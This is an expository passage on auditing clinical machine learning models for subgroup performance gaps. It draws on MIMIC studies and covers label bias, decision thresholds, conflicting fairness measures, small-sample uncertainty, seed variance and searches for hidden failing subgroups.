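A model can also do well for a group overall but badly for part of it. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, sorted the content of MIMIC-III notes into 50 topics and compared a death prediction model's error rates across five ethnic groups within each topic. In many topics the rates were similar for all groups, but they ranged from 12% to 30% among cancer patients and from 5% to 20% among cardiac patients. Some of this spread is probably chance, since the largest of many noisy gaps tends to overstate the true difference. But an audit by ethnicity alone would have missed the spread, because it would have averaged each group's errors over all topics.

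Combining attributes quickly produces groups with very few patients. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) divides a selection of MIMIC-IV cases by race and type of admission. It counts 2,155 Black patients among emergency admissions, but only 17 Black, 16 Hispanic and 12 Asian patients among urgent ones. If a tenth of patients die, a group of 17 would have about two deaths. Five ethnic categories, two sexes and three types of insurance make 30 combinations, or 60 if the auditor separates patients who died from those who survived. It is safer to list a few groups before seeing any results, with a reason for each, because an auditor who tests 60 groups will probably find one that looks bad by chance.

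### Women, or women who died

Yang and colleagues describe three ways to draw the groups. Fairness researchers often divide patients by attribute alone, for example into women and men. Those who study rare outcomes divide patients by label alone, into those who died and those who survived. Those who study shortcuts usually combine attribute and label, so that "women who died" is one of four groups.

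When the outcome is rare, groups divided by attribute alone can have different error rates even if the model treats everyone alike. A model that flags few patients makes most of its errors on patients who die, so a group with more deaths will have a higher error rate. This may explain part of what Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi found. Error rates were higher for publicly insured patients in intensive care, who died more often, and for privately insured patients at the psychiatric hospital, who returned more often. The researchers suggest instead that notes predict the outcome better for the group that uses a setting more regularly. That explanation fits the results poorly, because in both datasets the group they name as the regular users had the higher error rate.

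Death rates don't explain every gap, however. In the study by Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 10.3% of Hispanic patients and 10.9% of Black patients died, but the two groups had very different error rates. They divide such gaps into three parts:

- Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make, because the outcome depends on things nobody wrote in the notes.
- Bias, in the statistical sense, is the extra error of a type of model that is too simple to fit the group.
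- Variance is the extra error that comes from learning on one limited sample of patients instead of another.

More training patients reduce variance but not noise, and any of the three can produce a gap without a shortcut.

### Predicting death on MIMICNotes

MIMICNotes, the set of MIMIC notes in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, follows the design of the 2019 study. A small neural network predicts death in hospital from the notes for the first 48 hours of a stay, reduced to tf-idf values for 5,000 words. The attribute is sex, which combines with the outcome to give four groups. In the training data, the largest group has 8,359 patients and the smallest has 676. These counts and the ratio of the sexes imply that the largest group is men who survived and the smallest is women who died. About 9% of the men and 10% of the women died.

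The table compares ordinary training with another of the benchmark's methods, which flagged no patients. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy among patients who died and its accuracy among patients who survived.

| Result on test patients | Standard training | Method that flags nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 91.1% | 90.2% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 24.2% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 62.4% | 50.0% |
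| AUROC | 0.852 | 0.716 |

The 24.2% appears to reflect a failure to identify patients who died, more than a failure on one sex. The method that flags nobody is right 90.2% of the time, so 9.8% of the test patients died. A model with 91.1% average accuracy and 62.4% balanced accuracy must then have classified about 98% of the survivors correctly and flagged about 27% of the patients who died. If its sensitivity was 24% for one sex, it was about 29% for the other. That five-point gap could be chance with a few hundred deaths in each group, while the gap between patients who survived and patients who died is about 70 points.

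Words such as "he" and "she" make a patient's sex easy to detect, but a model would use sex as a shortcut only if sex also predicted death. In these data it barely does. Yang and colleagues report a Cramér's V of 0.01 between sex and death, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly related).

The method that flags nobody predicts survival for every patient, whatever the notes contain, and its worst-group accuracy is 0%. Worst-group accuracy can therefore be very low even when a model doesn't use sex. The model that Röösli and colleagues tested, which didn't use notes, also missed most of the patients who died.

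Yang and colleagues provide further evidence in their comparison of rules for deciding which version of a model to keep during training. On MIMICNotes, when they kept the version with the highest overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy was on average 19.9 points below that of the best version available. The gap was 10.0 points when they kept the version with the highest AUROC. The third rule was to calculate accuracy separately for patients who died and patients who survived, then keep the version for which the lower of the two figures was highest. With this rule, the gap was only 0.1 points. The rule used no information about sex, so it should have done worse if the model's main weakness had been one sex.

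None of this shows that the model is free of shortcuts. It might rely on a phrase such as "comfort measures only", or do badly for patients who needed an interpreter, and an audit by sex would not reveal either. If the auditors had grouped patients by sex alone, they would have found about 90% accuracy for both men and women and might have seen no problem.

The benchmark paper's main summary table gives 80.4% as the worst-group accuracy of standard training on MIMICNotes, while the detailed results give 24.2%. The higher figure can't be right. If the model were at least 80.4% accurate in all four groups, it would be at least that accurate both among patients who died and among those who survived, so its balanced accuracy could not be 62.4%. The summary table also gives a worst-group accuracy of 65.6% for the method that flags nobody, although that method's accuracy among patients who died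 is zero by definition.

### The threshold

The model has low sensitivity on MIMICNotes because it flags a patient only if the predicted risk of death is above 50%, and only one patient in ten dies. It ranks patients fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.852, and is well calibrated overall, with an average error of 2.2 percentage points. Most of the patients who died had a predicted risk below 50%, which may have been a fair estimate after two days of notes.

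A better threshold follows from the harm that each error does. Suppose that missing a patient who will die does harm *H*, and a false alarm does harm *F*. For a patient with risk *p*, not flagging costs *p* × *H* on average and flagging costs (1 − *p*) × *F*. Flagging is the better choice when

p > F / (F + H).

A threshold of 50% is right only if missed cases and false alarms are equally harmful. If missing a death is as bad as nine false alarms, the threshold should be 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. This rule assumes calibrated probabilities, so the hospital has to check calibration in each group first.

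Changing the threshold also helps distinguish a badly set threshold from a subgroup failure. In the first section's invented example of 1,000 patients, the model found 33% of the deaths in group A and 17% of those in group B at a threshold of 50%. At 10%, it would find 67% and 47%. Both shares rise substantially, so the threshold was a large part of the problem. The gap between the groups remains because the model underestimates the risk of most patients in group B, which no single threshold can correct.

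The hospital should choose the threshold on validation data, taken from patients who are not used in training or the final test. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024), a study of intensive care models, fixes one threshold this way and then compares accuracy between groups. An auditor who tries several thresholds on the test patients and reports the best one will make the model look better than it is. If the hospital plans to use a threshold of 10%, an audit at 50% gives little information about how the model will perform.

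### When the recorded outcome is wrong

So far the label has been death, which hospitals record reliably, but many other labels are less reliable. Label bias means that the recorded outcome is wrong or incomplete more often for one group than for another. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), which studies medical and other images, points out that the same errors can affect both the training labels and the test labels. An auditor who compares predictions with those test labels may then miss the problem.

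In the best-known case in health care, a model in routine use predicted patients' future medical costs, and health systems used the score to choose people for extra care. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) explains that Black patients had lower costs than comparably sick White patients because they had less access to care. The program therefore passed over many Black patients who needed extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues detected the problem in 2019 by showing that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score (summarized in Huang, Galal and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*). Testing the score against costs would have missed this, since a model can predict costs equally well for both groups, so the comparison needed a measure of illness that did not depend on spending.

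Unequal testing can have a similar effect on diagnoses. Suppose that 100 patients in each of two groups have an illness, but doctors order fewer tests in the second group, so the record shows 90 cases in the first and 60 in the second. A model that reproduces the record perfectly will have a measured sensitivity of 100% in both groups, but its real sensitivity is 90% in the first and 60% in the second.

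There is evidence that doctors test patients unequally. *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions* found that Black patients sent home from emergency departments were less likely than White patients to have had tests associated with their diagnosis. It found no such gap for patients admitted to hospital, so there may be more reason to doubt diagnosis labels from emergency visits than those from intensive care. A raw difference in testing could also mean that one group was less ill, so Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, paired Black and White emergency patients of the same age and sex with the same complaint and triage score.

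Equipment can introduce errors too. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, differ in accuracy between racial groups. If a developer defines respiratory failure by an oximeter reading, the device's error becomes label bias. The same article warns that a patient's race may be missing or wrong in the record, in which case an audit by race puts some patients in the wrong group.

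Even death in hospital can be a poor label for some purposes. A patient who goes home to die under hospice care counts as a survivor. If families in one group choose this more often, the label understates how many of the group's patients were dying, and so will a model trained on it. A hospital that wants to know who is dying could instead use deaths within 30 days, wherever they happen. If the label is a diagnosis, clinicians could reread a sample of records from each group without seeing the original label, although they can't find an illness that nobody tested for or described.

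### Why the measures conflict

Even if the labels are correct and the model is calibrated in every group, its performance will usually differ between groups on some measures when illness is more common in one group than in another.

Two hypothetical groups, C and D, have 1,000 patients each. The model gives every patient a risk of either 60% or 10%, and in both groups, the patients given each risk have the outcome at exactly that rate.

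| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 300 | 150 |
| Patients with a predicted risk of 60% | 400, of whom 240 are ill | 100, of whom 60 are ill |
| Patients with a predicted risk of 10% | 600, of whom 60 are ill | 900, of whom 90 are ill |

The obvious rule is to flag everyone with a risk of 60%. Precision is then 60% in both groups, but sensitivity is 80% in group C and 40% in group D. Sensitivity is lower in group D because more of its ill patients have notes that resemble those of low-risk patients, not because the model's risk estimates are wrong. The hospital could try to equalize sensitivity in two ways, shown in the second and third rows.

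| Rule | Sensitivity, C | Sensitivity, D | Precision, C | Precision, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone at 60% | 80% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Also flag 600 of the 900 low-risk patients in D | 80% | 80% | 60% | 17% |
| Flag only half of the high-risk patients in C, and all of those in D | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% |

The second rule finds 60 more ill patients in group D but raises 540 more false alarms. It also treats patients with the same 10% risk differently, depending on their group. The third rule makes sensitivity and precision equal while the scores stay calibrated, but only by not flagging 200 high-risk patients in group C, 120 of them ill, and it doesn't help anyone in group D. Chen, Johansson and Sontag consider corrections that randomize predictions ethically unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring severity.

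Even the third rule leaves one inequality. It flags 11% of the healthy patients in group C and 5% of those in group D. If *p* is the share of patients who are ill, then in any group

false-alarm rate = sensitivity × [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision],

where the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy patients whom the model flags. If two groups have the same sensitivity and the same precision but different values of *p*, their false-alarm rates have to differ, unless the model makes no false alarms or finds nobody. Chen, Johansson and Sontag cite a related result by Alexandra Chouldechova: a classifier can't be calibrated in every group and also have equal rates of misses and false alarms, unless its predictions are perfect or the groups are equally ill.

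Precision was equal under the first rule only because the model had just two scores. If half of the flagged patients in group C had a risk of 90% and the rest 60%, precision in that group would be 75%, and calibration would still be perfect. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives a method for finding the best rule that equalizes both precision and the share of unflagged patients who are ill between groups. With several groups, such a rule may not exist, and the paper suggests looking for rules that minimize the differences.

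The conflict grows with the difference in illness rates between the groups. It is slight between men and women in MIMICNotes, whose death rates are about 9% and 10%. It would be much larger between patients under 50 and patients over 80.

### Which error does the harm

Researchers have not settled on one measure. Huang and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of racial bias in clinical models, nine of which used only one measure each. Five studies compared sensitivity or its complement, the share of ill patients missed, and four compared accuracy. Two concluded that there was no racial bias, one after comparing AUROC and the other after testing whether race influenced a score. Neither method counts the ill patients a model misses. Both conclusions may be right, but a hospital worried about missed patients would need to count those patients.

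In triage, staff use the model to decide whom to see first, and an ill patient without a flag may wait for hours. This is a good reason to compare sensitivity between groups at the threshold the hospital will use. Precision matters too, because each false alarm takes time from other patients, and staff may start to ignore flags for a group in which most are false. Improving one tends to worsen the other. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, models with higher worst-group accuracy generally had poorer calibration and lower precision on the label where precision was worst. A sensible audit of a triage model would set a minimum sensitivity for every group and then report how many false alarms each group gets at that sensitivity.

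Risk prediction is different because people use the probability itself. A doctor who tells a family that the risk of death is 20% needs that number to mean the same thing for every patient, so calibration within groups is a better measure here. Calibration is also useful when wards will later choose different thresholds. But a model that gave every patient in a group the group's average risk would be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide which patients need attention, so the auditor should also check AUROC within each group.

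When a classifier extracts facts from notes, the outcome is what the note contains, and the label usually comes from people who have read it. The harm from an error depends on how the extracted fact is used. If a social worker will call every patient whose notes mention homelessness, a patient whose mention is missed won't get a call, so sensitivity matters most. If software automatically writes "opioid misuse" into the record, a false entry may stay there for years, so precision matters more. One model for finding opioid misuse in notes, included in a review by Huang and colleagues, missed a larger share of Black patients than of White patients.

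Researchers also use extraction to count cases, and unequal sensitivity can then make groups with the same rate of disease appear to differ. If 10% of each of two groups have had pneumonia, and a program finds 90% of the cases in one group and 70% in the other, a study with no false alarms will report rates of 9% and 7%. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* cites a comparison in which the accuracy of widely used programs for identifying pneumonia and sepsis in health records varied by gender, race and ethnicity.

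## Measuring performance in small groups and in groups nobody labelled

Once a hospital has chosen its groups and its measure of error, it has to estimate that error from the patients it has. Sensitivity is especially hard to estimate because only patients with the outcome count toward it. If a classifier predicts death and six patients in a group of 49 died, the estimate of its sensitivity for that group depends on those six people.

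### What a few deaths can show

Suppose five patients in a small group died and the model flagged three of them, a sensitivity of 60%. Because chance can move this figure a lot with so few deaths, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. A model with a true sensitivity at the lower limit would flag three or more of the five deaths only 2.5% of the time, and one at the upper limit would flag three or fewer equally rarely. The model may therefore miss most deaths in this group or almost none.

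For larger samples, a simple formula gives the number of patients needed to estimate a sensitivity *p* to within a margin *d*:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.0025, or about 246. All 246 patients must have the condition. If 10% of patients in the group have it, the hospital needs about 2,460 patients from that group.

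Most groups in MIMIC test sets are much smaller than this. About 13% of patients died in the MIMIC-III data that Amir and colleagues used to predict death in hospital. The table below applies that rate to four ethnic groups in their test set, assuming that a model finds roughly 60% of the deaths in each.

| Group | Test patients | Expected deaths | Deaths found (supposed) | 95% interval for sensitivity |
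|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,860 | 242 | 145 | 53% to 66% |
| Black | 226 | 29 | 17 | 39% to 76% |
| Hispanic | 84 | 11 | 7 | 31% to 89% |
| Asian | 49 | 6 | 4 | 22% to 96% |

A difference between two groups is even less certain, because both estimates contain error. With these numbers, a gap in sensitivity between Black and White patients would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way.

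A bigger test set would help, but MIMIC-III has few patients in some groups. The 25,879 adults whom Chen and colleagues selected for their 2018 study of death prediction included 583 Asian and 832 Hispanic patients, of whom about 83 and 86 died. Even if an auditor could test a model on all of them, an estimated sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of more than 8 percentage points in each group. Cross-validation comes close to testing a model on every patient. It trains several models, each with a different part of the data held back for testing, so that each patient is used for testing once.

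Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, studied how such limits affect an audit. They created synthetic patient data for 16 diseases, with known gaps between groups on 15 social attributes such as income and housing. For each attribute, they counted the diseases for which the audit found a statistically significant gap. This count had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap detectable in the sample. Whether an audit finds a problem therefore depends partly on how many patients with the condition are in the smaller group.

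When an audit finds no gap, there may be none, the group may have been too small to reveal one, or the auditor may have tested the wrong features. Roy and colleagues built a tool to detect gaps that come from proxies. It classified all 144 controlled cases correctly, but when they gave it the wrong list of proxies, it recognized none of 48 cases and gave no warning. These results come from synthetic data, so the exact figures may not carry over to hospital records, but the ability to detect a gap still depends on sample size, because that follows from the arithmetic.

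Many studies calculate intervals with the bootstrap. They draw patients at random from the test set, allowing the same patient to be drawn more than once, then recalculate the result, and do this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *One Size Fits None* (2025) used the bootstrap for a model that predicts death and found that results varied widely in the smaller groups.

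Wide intervals are appropriate for small groups, but the bootstrap can give intervals that are far too narrow. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that the bootstrap is unreliable for extremely small samples. If a model identifies all five deaths in a group, every bootstrap sample will show a sensitivity of 100%, and the interval will have no width. The exact method gives an interval from 48% to 100%.

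*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* proposes a Bayesian model, which combines the data with a prior assumption about plausible values. Suppose an auditor assumes a sensitivity of 60% and gives this assumption the weight of 20 deaths. If the classifier finds only one of five deaths in a group, the combined estimate is (12 + 1)/25, or 52%. This estimate is steadier than the raw 20%, but the assumption could hide a real failure, so the auditor should report both figures.

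### Equally good models with different gaps

Training adds another source of chance, because the training program makes random choices determined by a number called a seed. Amir and colleagues trained classifiers on top of ClinicalBERT with 1,000 pairs of seeds, keeping everything else the same. One seed in each pair set the order of the training examples, and the other set the model's starting values. They measured AUROC for death in hospital and for each of 25 conditions.

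They then imitated a developer who wants the best model. For each task, they took the pair of seeds with the highest AUROC on validation patients, along with every other pair within 0.01 of it. A developer looking only at overall performance would have little reason to prefer one of these models to another. But their subgroup results varied widely on the test patients. For shock, a dangerous failure of blood flow, subgroup AUROC ranged from roughly 0.1 below a model's overall AUROC to 0.05 above it.

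Amir and colleagues tested three rules for choosing the fairest of these models: the highest average AUROC across subgroups, the smallest average difference between subgroup and overall AUROC, and the highest overall AUROC after subtracting that difference. None gave a statistically significant improvement. In most tasks, the gaps among validation patients had little or no correlation with the gaps among test patients, so a model that looked fair on validation patients was hardly more likely to look fair on test patients.

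Choosing models by overall performance helped somewhat. The gaps between the best and worst subgroups were smaller among the top models than among all 1,000, and there was no sign that better overall performance came at the expense of subgroups.

The researchers cut every group in the test data to the size of the smallest one to find out how much of the variation came from small group sizes. Results for the majority groups then varied about as much as those for minorities. The way AUROC is calculated helps explain why. With six deaths and 43 survivors, AUROC is based on 258 pairs, each matching a patient who died with one who survived. If a new seed moves one patient who died from the top of the ranking to the bottom, AUROC falls by 43/258, or 0.17. Among White patients, with about 242 deaths, the same change would lower it by 0.004.

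Training a model several times with different random seeds shows how much a gap between groups depends on chance in training. It doesn't add test patients, so even a thousand models tested on the same 49 Asian patients provide little evidence about other Asian patients. The hospital will use one particular model, so it has to audit that model as well as the average across seeds.

### Gaps by sex, language, ethnicity and insurance

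In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) looked for performance gaps between groups across 57 tasks. One was predicting death in hospital. The other 56 came from 28 diagnosis tasks, which they ran once with all the selected notes and once with only an early note. They trained a version of BERT on MIMIC-III notes and gave its representation of a patient's notes to a classifier, along with the patient's age and three severity scores. For each task, they chose the threshold that best balanced precision and sensitivity on validation patients.

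The study compared groups by sex, language, ethnicity and insurance on three measures: the share of all patients the model flags, sensitivity (the share of patients with the condition whom it flags) and specificity (the share of patients without the condition whom it doesn't flag). It used 1,000 bootstrap samples to calculate a 95% interval for each gap, and found significant gaps for all four attributes, often in favor of the majority group.

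The same study tested what associations such language models contain. The researchers gave SciBERT, a model trained on scientific papers, a sentence adapted from a real note about a patient who "became belligerent and violent", and had it fill in where staff sent the patient. The model filled in "hospital" when the sentence called the patient white or Caucasian, and "prison" when the sentence said black or African American. This association is disturbing in a model that will process notes, but it doesn't show how many patients a classifier built on the model would fail.

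Amir and colleagues repeated 29 of the 57 tasks with 100 seeds. The table gives their average results for sensitivity. Each row compares one group with all other patients.

| Group | Tasks with a significant gap (of 29) | Share of those gaps in the group's favor |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 3.0 | 68% |
| English speakers | 3.1 | 50% |
| White patients | 2.5 | 93% |
| Black patients | 3.8 | 38% |
| Hispanic patients | 5.1 | 8% |
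| Asian patients | 6.1 | 54% |
| Medicare | 15.0 | 94% |
| Private insurance | 7.1 | 11% |
| Medicaid | 9.0 | 9% |

If there were no real gaps, testing 29 tasks at the 5% level would still produce about 1.5 significant ones. The figures for sex, language and White patients are not far above that. Asian patients had gaps in more tasks, but about half of those gaps favored them. If the model consistently served Asian patients worse, most of the gaps would be against them. The even split looks more like noise, which bootstrap intervals may understate in such a small group.

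The performance gaps between insurance groups are probably not due to chance, because they are numerous and consistent. The model had higher sensitivity for Medicare patients in almost all of the 15 tasks, but it also had lower specificity for them in about 23 tasks and flagged them more often in about 24. This pattern is typical when one threshold is used for groups with different rates of illness, and Medicare patients, who are mostly older, probably have more of these conditions. The pattern was reversed for Hispanic patients, with lower sensitivity, higher specificity and fewer flags.

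Even a well-calibrated model that doesn't rely on shortcuts can produce such gaps, so an auditor could check calibration within each insurance group and compare patients of similar age before looking for words that might be causing them.

The number of significant gaps also changed with the seed. For sensitivity, the standard deviation of that number was typically one or two tasks per comparison, and the share of gaps that favored a particular group had a standard deviation of up to 29 percentage points. Some individual runs differed by more than this. A team that trained each model once could have reached noticeably different conclusions about men and women, though probably not about Medicare.

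### A 21-point gap in 29 patients

A large gap in a small group can disappear when more patients become available. In *Toward structuring real-world data*, Preston, Wei and colleagues (2023) trained models to extract facts about a patient's cancer from pathology reports, radiology reports and operative notes. They took the correct answers from a cancer registry covering 135,107 patients in several western US states. They trained the models on Oregon patients and compared results by sex and ethnicity on other Oregon patients.

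They used the "80% rule", under which a group's accuracy should be at least 80% of the comparison group's. The models passed in almost every comparison. The exception was tumor location, which the model identified correctly for 48.3% of patients listed as Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander and 69.6% of White patients, a ratio of 69%.

The test included only 29 Pacific Islander patients, so 48.3% means the model was right for 14 of them. The 95% interval runs from about 29% to 67%, which just excludes the 69.6% accuracy for White patients. If the model's true accuracy for Pacific Islanders were also 69.6%, it would get 14 or fewer right in about one of every 75 samples this size.

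The researchers tested eight tasks across several groups. If they had tested only this group on this task, a result with a 1-in-75 probability of occurring by chance would be fairly strong evidence. But in 40 independent comparisons with the same odds, the probability that at least one would look this bad by chance is about 41%.

Preston and colleagues checked whether the model was using ethnicity and found that ethnicity-related words, such as surnames and places, made up less than 2% of the words to which it gave the most weight. This is weak evidence, because a word's weight doesn't always match its effect on the prediction. As a better check, they tested the model on patients from other locations, which gave them more than ten times as much data. The difference between Pacific Islanders and other groups was then less than 3%, and they concluded that the original gap was most likely due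 to chance.

The larger test makes a general failure of 21 points very unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the model worked equally well for Pacific Islanders in Oregon, since patients and records elsewhere may differ. If a small group shows a worrying gap, finding more patients from that group is usually more informative than further analysis of the same few.

The registry also contained errors. The researchers reviewed 50 apparent mistakes about tumor location and found that many were the registrar's. In a group of 29 patients, a few wrong labels could noticeably change the measured accuracy.

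### What different gaps call for

If a gap persists in a larger sample, the developer has to find out what causes it. Chen and colleagues showed how dividing error into bias, variance and noise can help. Averaged over many possible training sets, the gap between two groups is

gap = |difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance|.

The three differences can partly cancel, so two groups may have similar error rates for different reasons.

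A more flexible type of model may reduce a difference in bias. Training on more patients, particularly from the group with the higher error, can reduce a difference in variance. Reducing a difference in noise requires new information, such as laboratory results or a fuller medical history. Without it, a developer can close that gap only by making predictions worse than they could be.

To estimate the parts, the developer trains the model repeatedly on larger and larger samples and plots each group's error. The curve usually follows

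error(n) = α × n^(−β) + δ,

where *n* is the number of training patients. The first term shrinks as the sample grows and mostly reflects variance. The remainder, δ, combines noise and bias.

Suppose a group's error is 1/√n + 0.08. The error is 13% with 400 training patients and 10.5% with 1,600, so collecting data from more patients is worthwhile. If the constant term δ were 0.12 instead of 0.08, the error would stay above 12% however many patients the developer added. Changing the type of model would show whether some of that 12% is bias, because noise is the same for every model that uses the same information.

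Chen and colleagues applied this method to adults who stayed in intensive care for more than 48 hours. They trained a logistic regression on the notes from the first 48 hours, using tf-idf values for the 10,000 most common words. It predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.81. Error differed significantly between the five ethnic groups. It was highest for patients in the "other" group and lowest for Hispanic patients, rather than for White patients, who were the largest group.

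The table shows each group's size and death rate, and its error rate in two of the 50 topics the researchers found in the notes.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 583 | 2,327 | 832 | 3,761 | 18,377 |
| Died in hospital | 14.2% | 10.9% | 10.3% | 18.4% | 13.4% |
| Error rate, cancer topic | 21.6% | 25.4% | 12.3% | 30.2% | 18.5% |
| Error rate, cardiac topic | 5.4% | 5.3% | 3.8% | 20.4% | 10.0% |

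Patients under "other" had the highest error rate in both topics and also the highest death rate, which may explain part of the difference. Without this group, the range of error rates shrinks from 17 points to 6 for cardiac patients. It remains wide for cancer patients, at 13 points, although their death rates may also have differed between groups.

Some of the gaps between groups narrowed as the researchers added training patients, which suggests that variance contributed to those gaps. For cancer patients, they estimated that adding more patients would not reduce the error, and they recommended collecting more information about each patient instead.

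A shortcut can also produce a gap that more data won't close. For example, adding thousands of patients from the same wards would make a model rely even more on a phrase that only some nurses use. The error curve would flatten, as it does when information is missing, so the method can't distinguish the two causes.

### Groups with unusual diagnoses

A small number of training patients is an obvious explanation for poor results in a minority group, but it often fits the evidence badly. Shim, Lowet and colleagues (2022), in *An exploratory data analysis*, studied a neural network that assigns 50 common billing codes to MIMIC-III discharge summaries. They trained it on 8,066 summaries and tested it on 1,729. For each patient, they calculated the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity:

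F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity).

They also measured how unusual each patient's codes were. In the formula below, *u* lists each code's average frequency in the data, and *v* has a 1 for each code the patient has and a 0 for the rest.

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Suppose there are only three codes: hypertension (40% of patients), heart failure (30%) and drug overdose (5%). A patient with both hypertension and heart failure has a distance of 0.01, and a patient with only an overdose has a distance of 0.90.

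| Group | Share of training data | Average distance | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 18–29 | 3.7% | 0.746 | 48.2% |
| Age 50–69 | 36.3% | 0.610 | 60.9% |
| Age 90 and over | 5.3% | 0.560 | 65.0% |
| White | 70.1% | 0.610 | 60.8% |
| Hispanic | 3.9% | 0.646 | 56.0% |

The model did worst for patients aged 18 to 29 and best for those over 90, though both groups were small. Across all the groups, F1 had a correlation of −0.95 with distance and 0.43 with group size, but the correlation with group size was not statistically significant. Differences between ethnic groups were not significant either, so the lower score for Hispanic patients may be due to chance.

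The distance measure also depends on how many codes a patient has, which is a weakness. In the example with three codes, a patient with only hypertension has a distance of 0.20, even though hypertension is the most common diagnosis. Young patients in MIMIC-III have fewer codes than older ones, so their large distance may partly reflect short lists of ordinary diagnoses.

Jones, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models*, used a measure that avoids most of this problem. They averaged the codes within each group, then compared that average with the average for all test patients, so the typical number of codes largely cancels out. For the comparison they used Clinical Longformer, the best of three language models they trained on MIMIC-IV discharge summaries.

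This model found 36.5% of the correct codes for patients aged 18 to 29 and 70.6% for those over 90, although the older group was less than half the size. The correlation between distance and the F1 score, averaged over codes, was −0.97. Group size again did not correlate significantly with performance.

That correlation is strong largely because of one group, patients aged 18 to 29. Their distance was 0.357, while no other group's exceeded 0.095, and their F1 score was 49%, compared with 57% to 61% for every other group. When Jones and colleagues divided patients by both ethnicity and sex, the correlation across the ten groups was −0.61 and no longer significant, though it was significant when they combined insurance and ethnicity. There is therefore good evidence that these models do badly for young adults, but weaker evidence that unusual diagnoses explain differences between ethnic groups.

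The choice of measure could have hidden the problem with young adults. Clinical Longformer assigned exactly the right set of codes to 30.9% of them, compared with 12.7% of all patients. A complete set is easier to get right when it is short or empty, so young adults appeared to be the best-served age group by this measure, even though they were the worst served.

A group's size in the training data is a poor guide to how well the model performs on it, but an auditor still needs enough test patients from the group to measure a failure. Comparing each group's diagnoses with those of all patients takes little work and may reveal groups that nobody thought to check, such as young adults in a study of race and sex.

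### Searching for failing groups without labels

Some failing groups don't correspond to any field in the record. They might be patients whose notes came from one ward, or patients whose nurses left out a customary phrase. Chen and colleagues extracted topics from notes, which was an early way to find such groups.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested a more general method. They used 223,228 chest X-rays instead of notes, and their classifier looked for an enlarged heart. The search has four steps:

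1. Represent each case as a list of numbers. The researchers used CLIP, a general model trained on images and text, so that similar images had similar lists. They added the prediction of the classifier under test.
2. Cluster the cases. They used 22,263 validation images and a statistical model that treats the data as a set of overlapping clouds. They fixed the number of clouds at 15.
3. Test on fresh data. They assigned each of 22,281 new images to one of the 15 clusters and measured the classifier's performance in each cluster.
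4. Correct for many comparisons. They compared each cluster with all the other images and used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons.

Fresh data matter because the worst of many small groups usually looks worse than it is. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 60% in all 15 clusters, and each cluster contains ten patients with the condition. There is a 57% chance that the model finds three or fewer of the ten in at least one cluster. An auditor who picked the worst cluster and reported its result from the same data would often report a failure that doesn't exist. On new patients, the cluster's measured sensitivity would probably be about 60%.

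If an auditor makes 15 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 54%. A Bonferroni correction keeps that probability below 5% by lowering the level for each comparison to 0.33%. At this stricter level, the auditor needs about 550 patients with the condition in each cluster, instead of 246, to estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points.

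Sensitivity in the 15 clusters ranged from 0.10 to 0.98, and seven clusters differed significantly from the rest. Among groups based on recorded attributes such as sex, race and type of image, it ranged only from 0.39 to 0.60. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the search exposes larger gaps than the usual audit.

The method caused part of that difference. The clustering used the classifier's predictions, so it could group flagged images together. The cluster with a sensitivity of 0.98 had a specificity of 0.02, which means the classifier flagged almost every image in it. High sensitivity is unavoidable in such a cluster. Likewise, a cluster of mostly unflagged images will have low sensitivity, even if the images have nothing else in common.

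Other clusters are harder to dismiss. One contained an unusual number of men with a high body mass index, and the classifier found only about 10% of the enlarged hearts in it. Its AUROC there was 0.77, compared with 0.86 overall. Another contained many images with pacemakers, which the classifier could be using as a shortcut because they are a sign of earlier heart trouble. To test the search against a known answer, the researchers added two artificial marks to the images, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, and made both more common among patients with enlarged hearts. The search correctly separated images with neither mark, one mark or both.

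To describe the clusters, the researchers compared each one with the rest of the data on recorded attributes such as age, other illnesses and the angle of the X-ray. They could not fully explain several clusters, and two with similar descriptions differed by 24 points in sensitivity. The clusters also depended on the representation. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical data, four of the 15 clusters were associated with lung disease, up from none. An auditor should therefore try more than one representation and trust a failing group more if it appears with each one.

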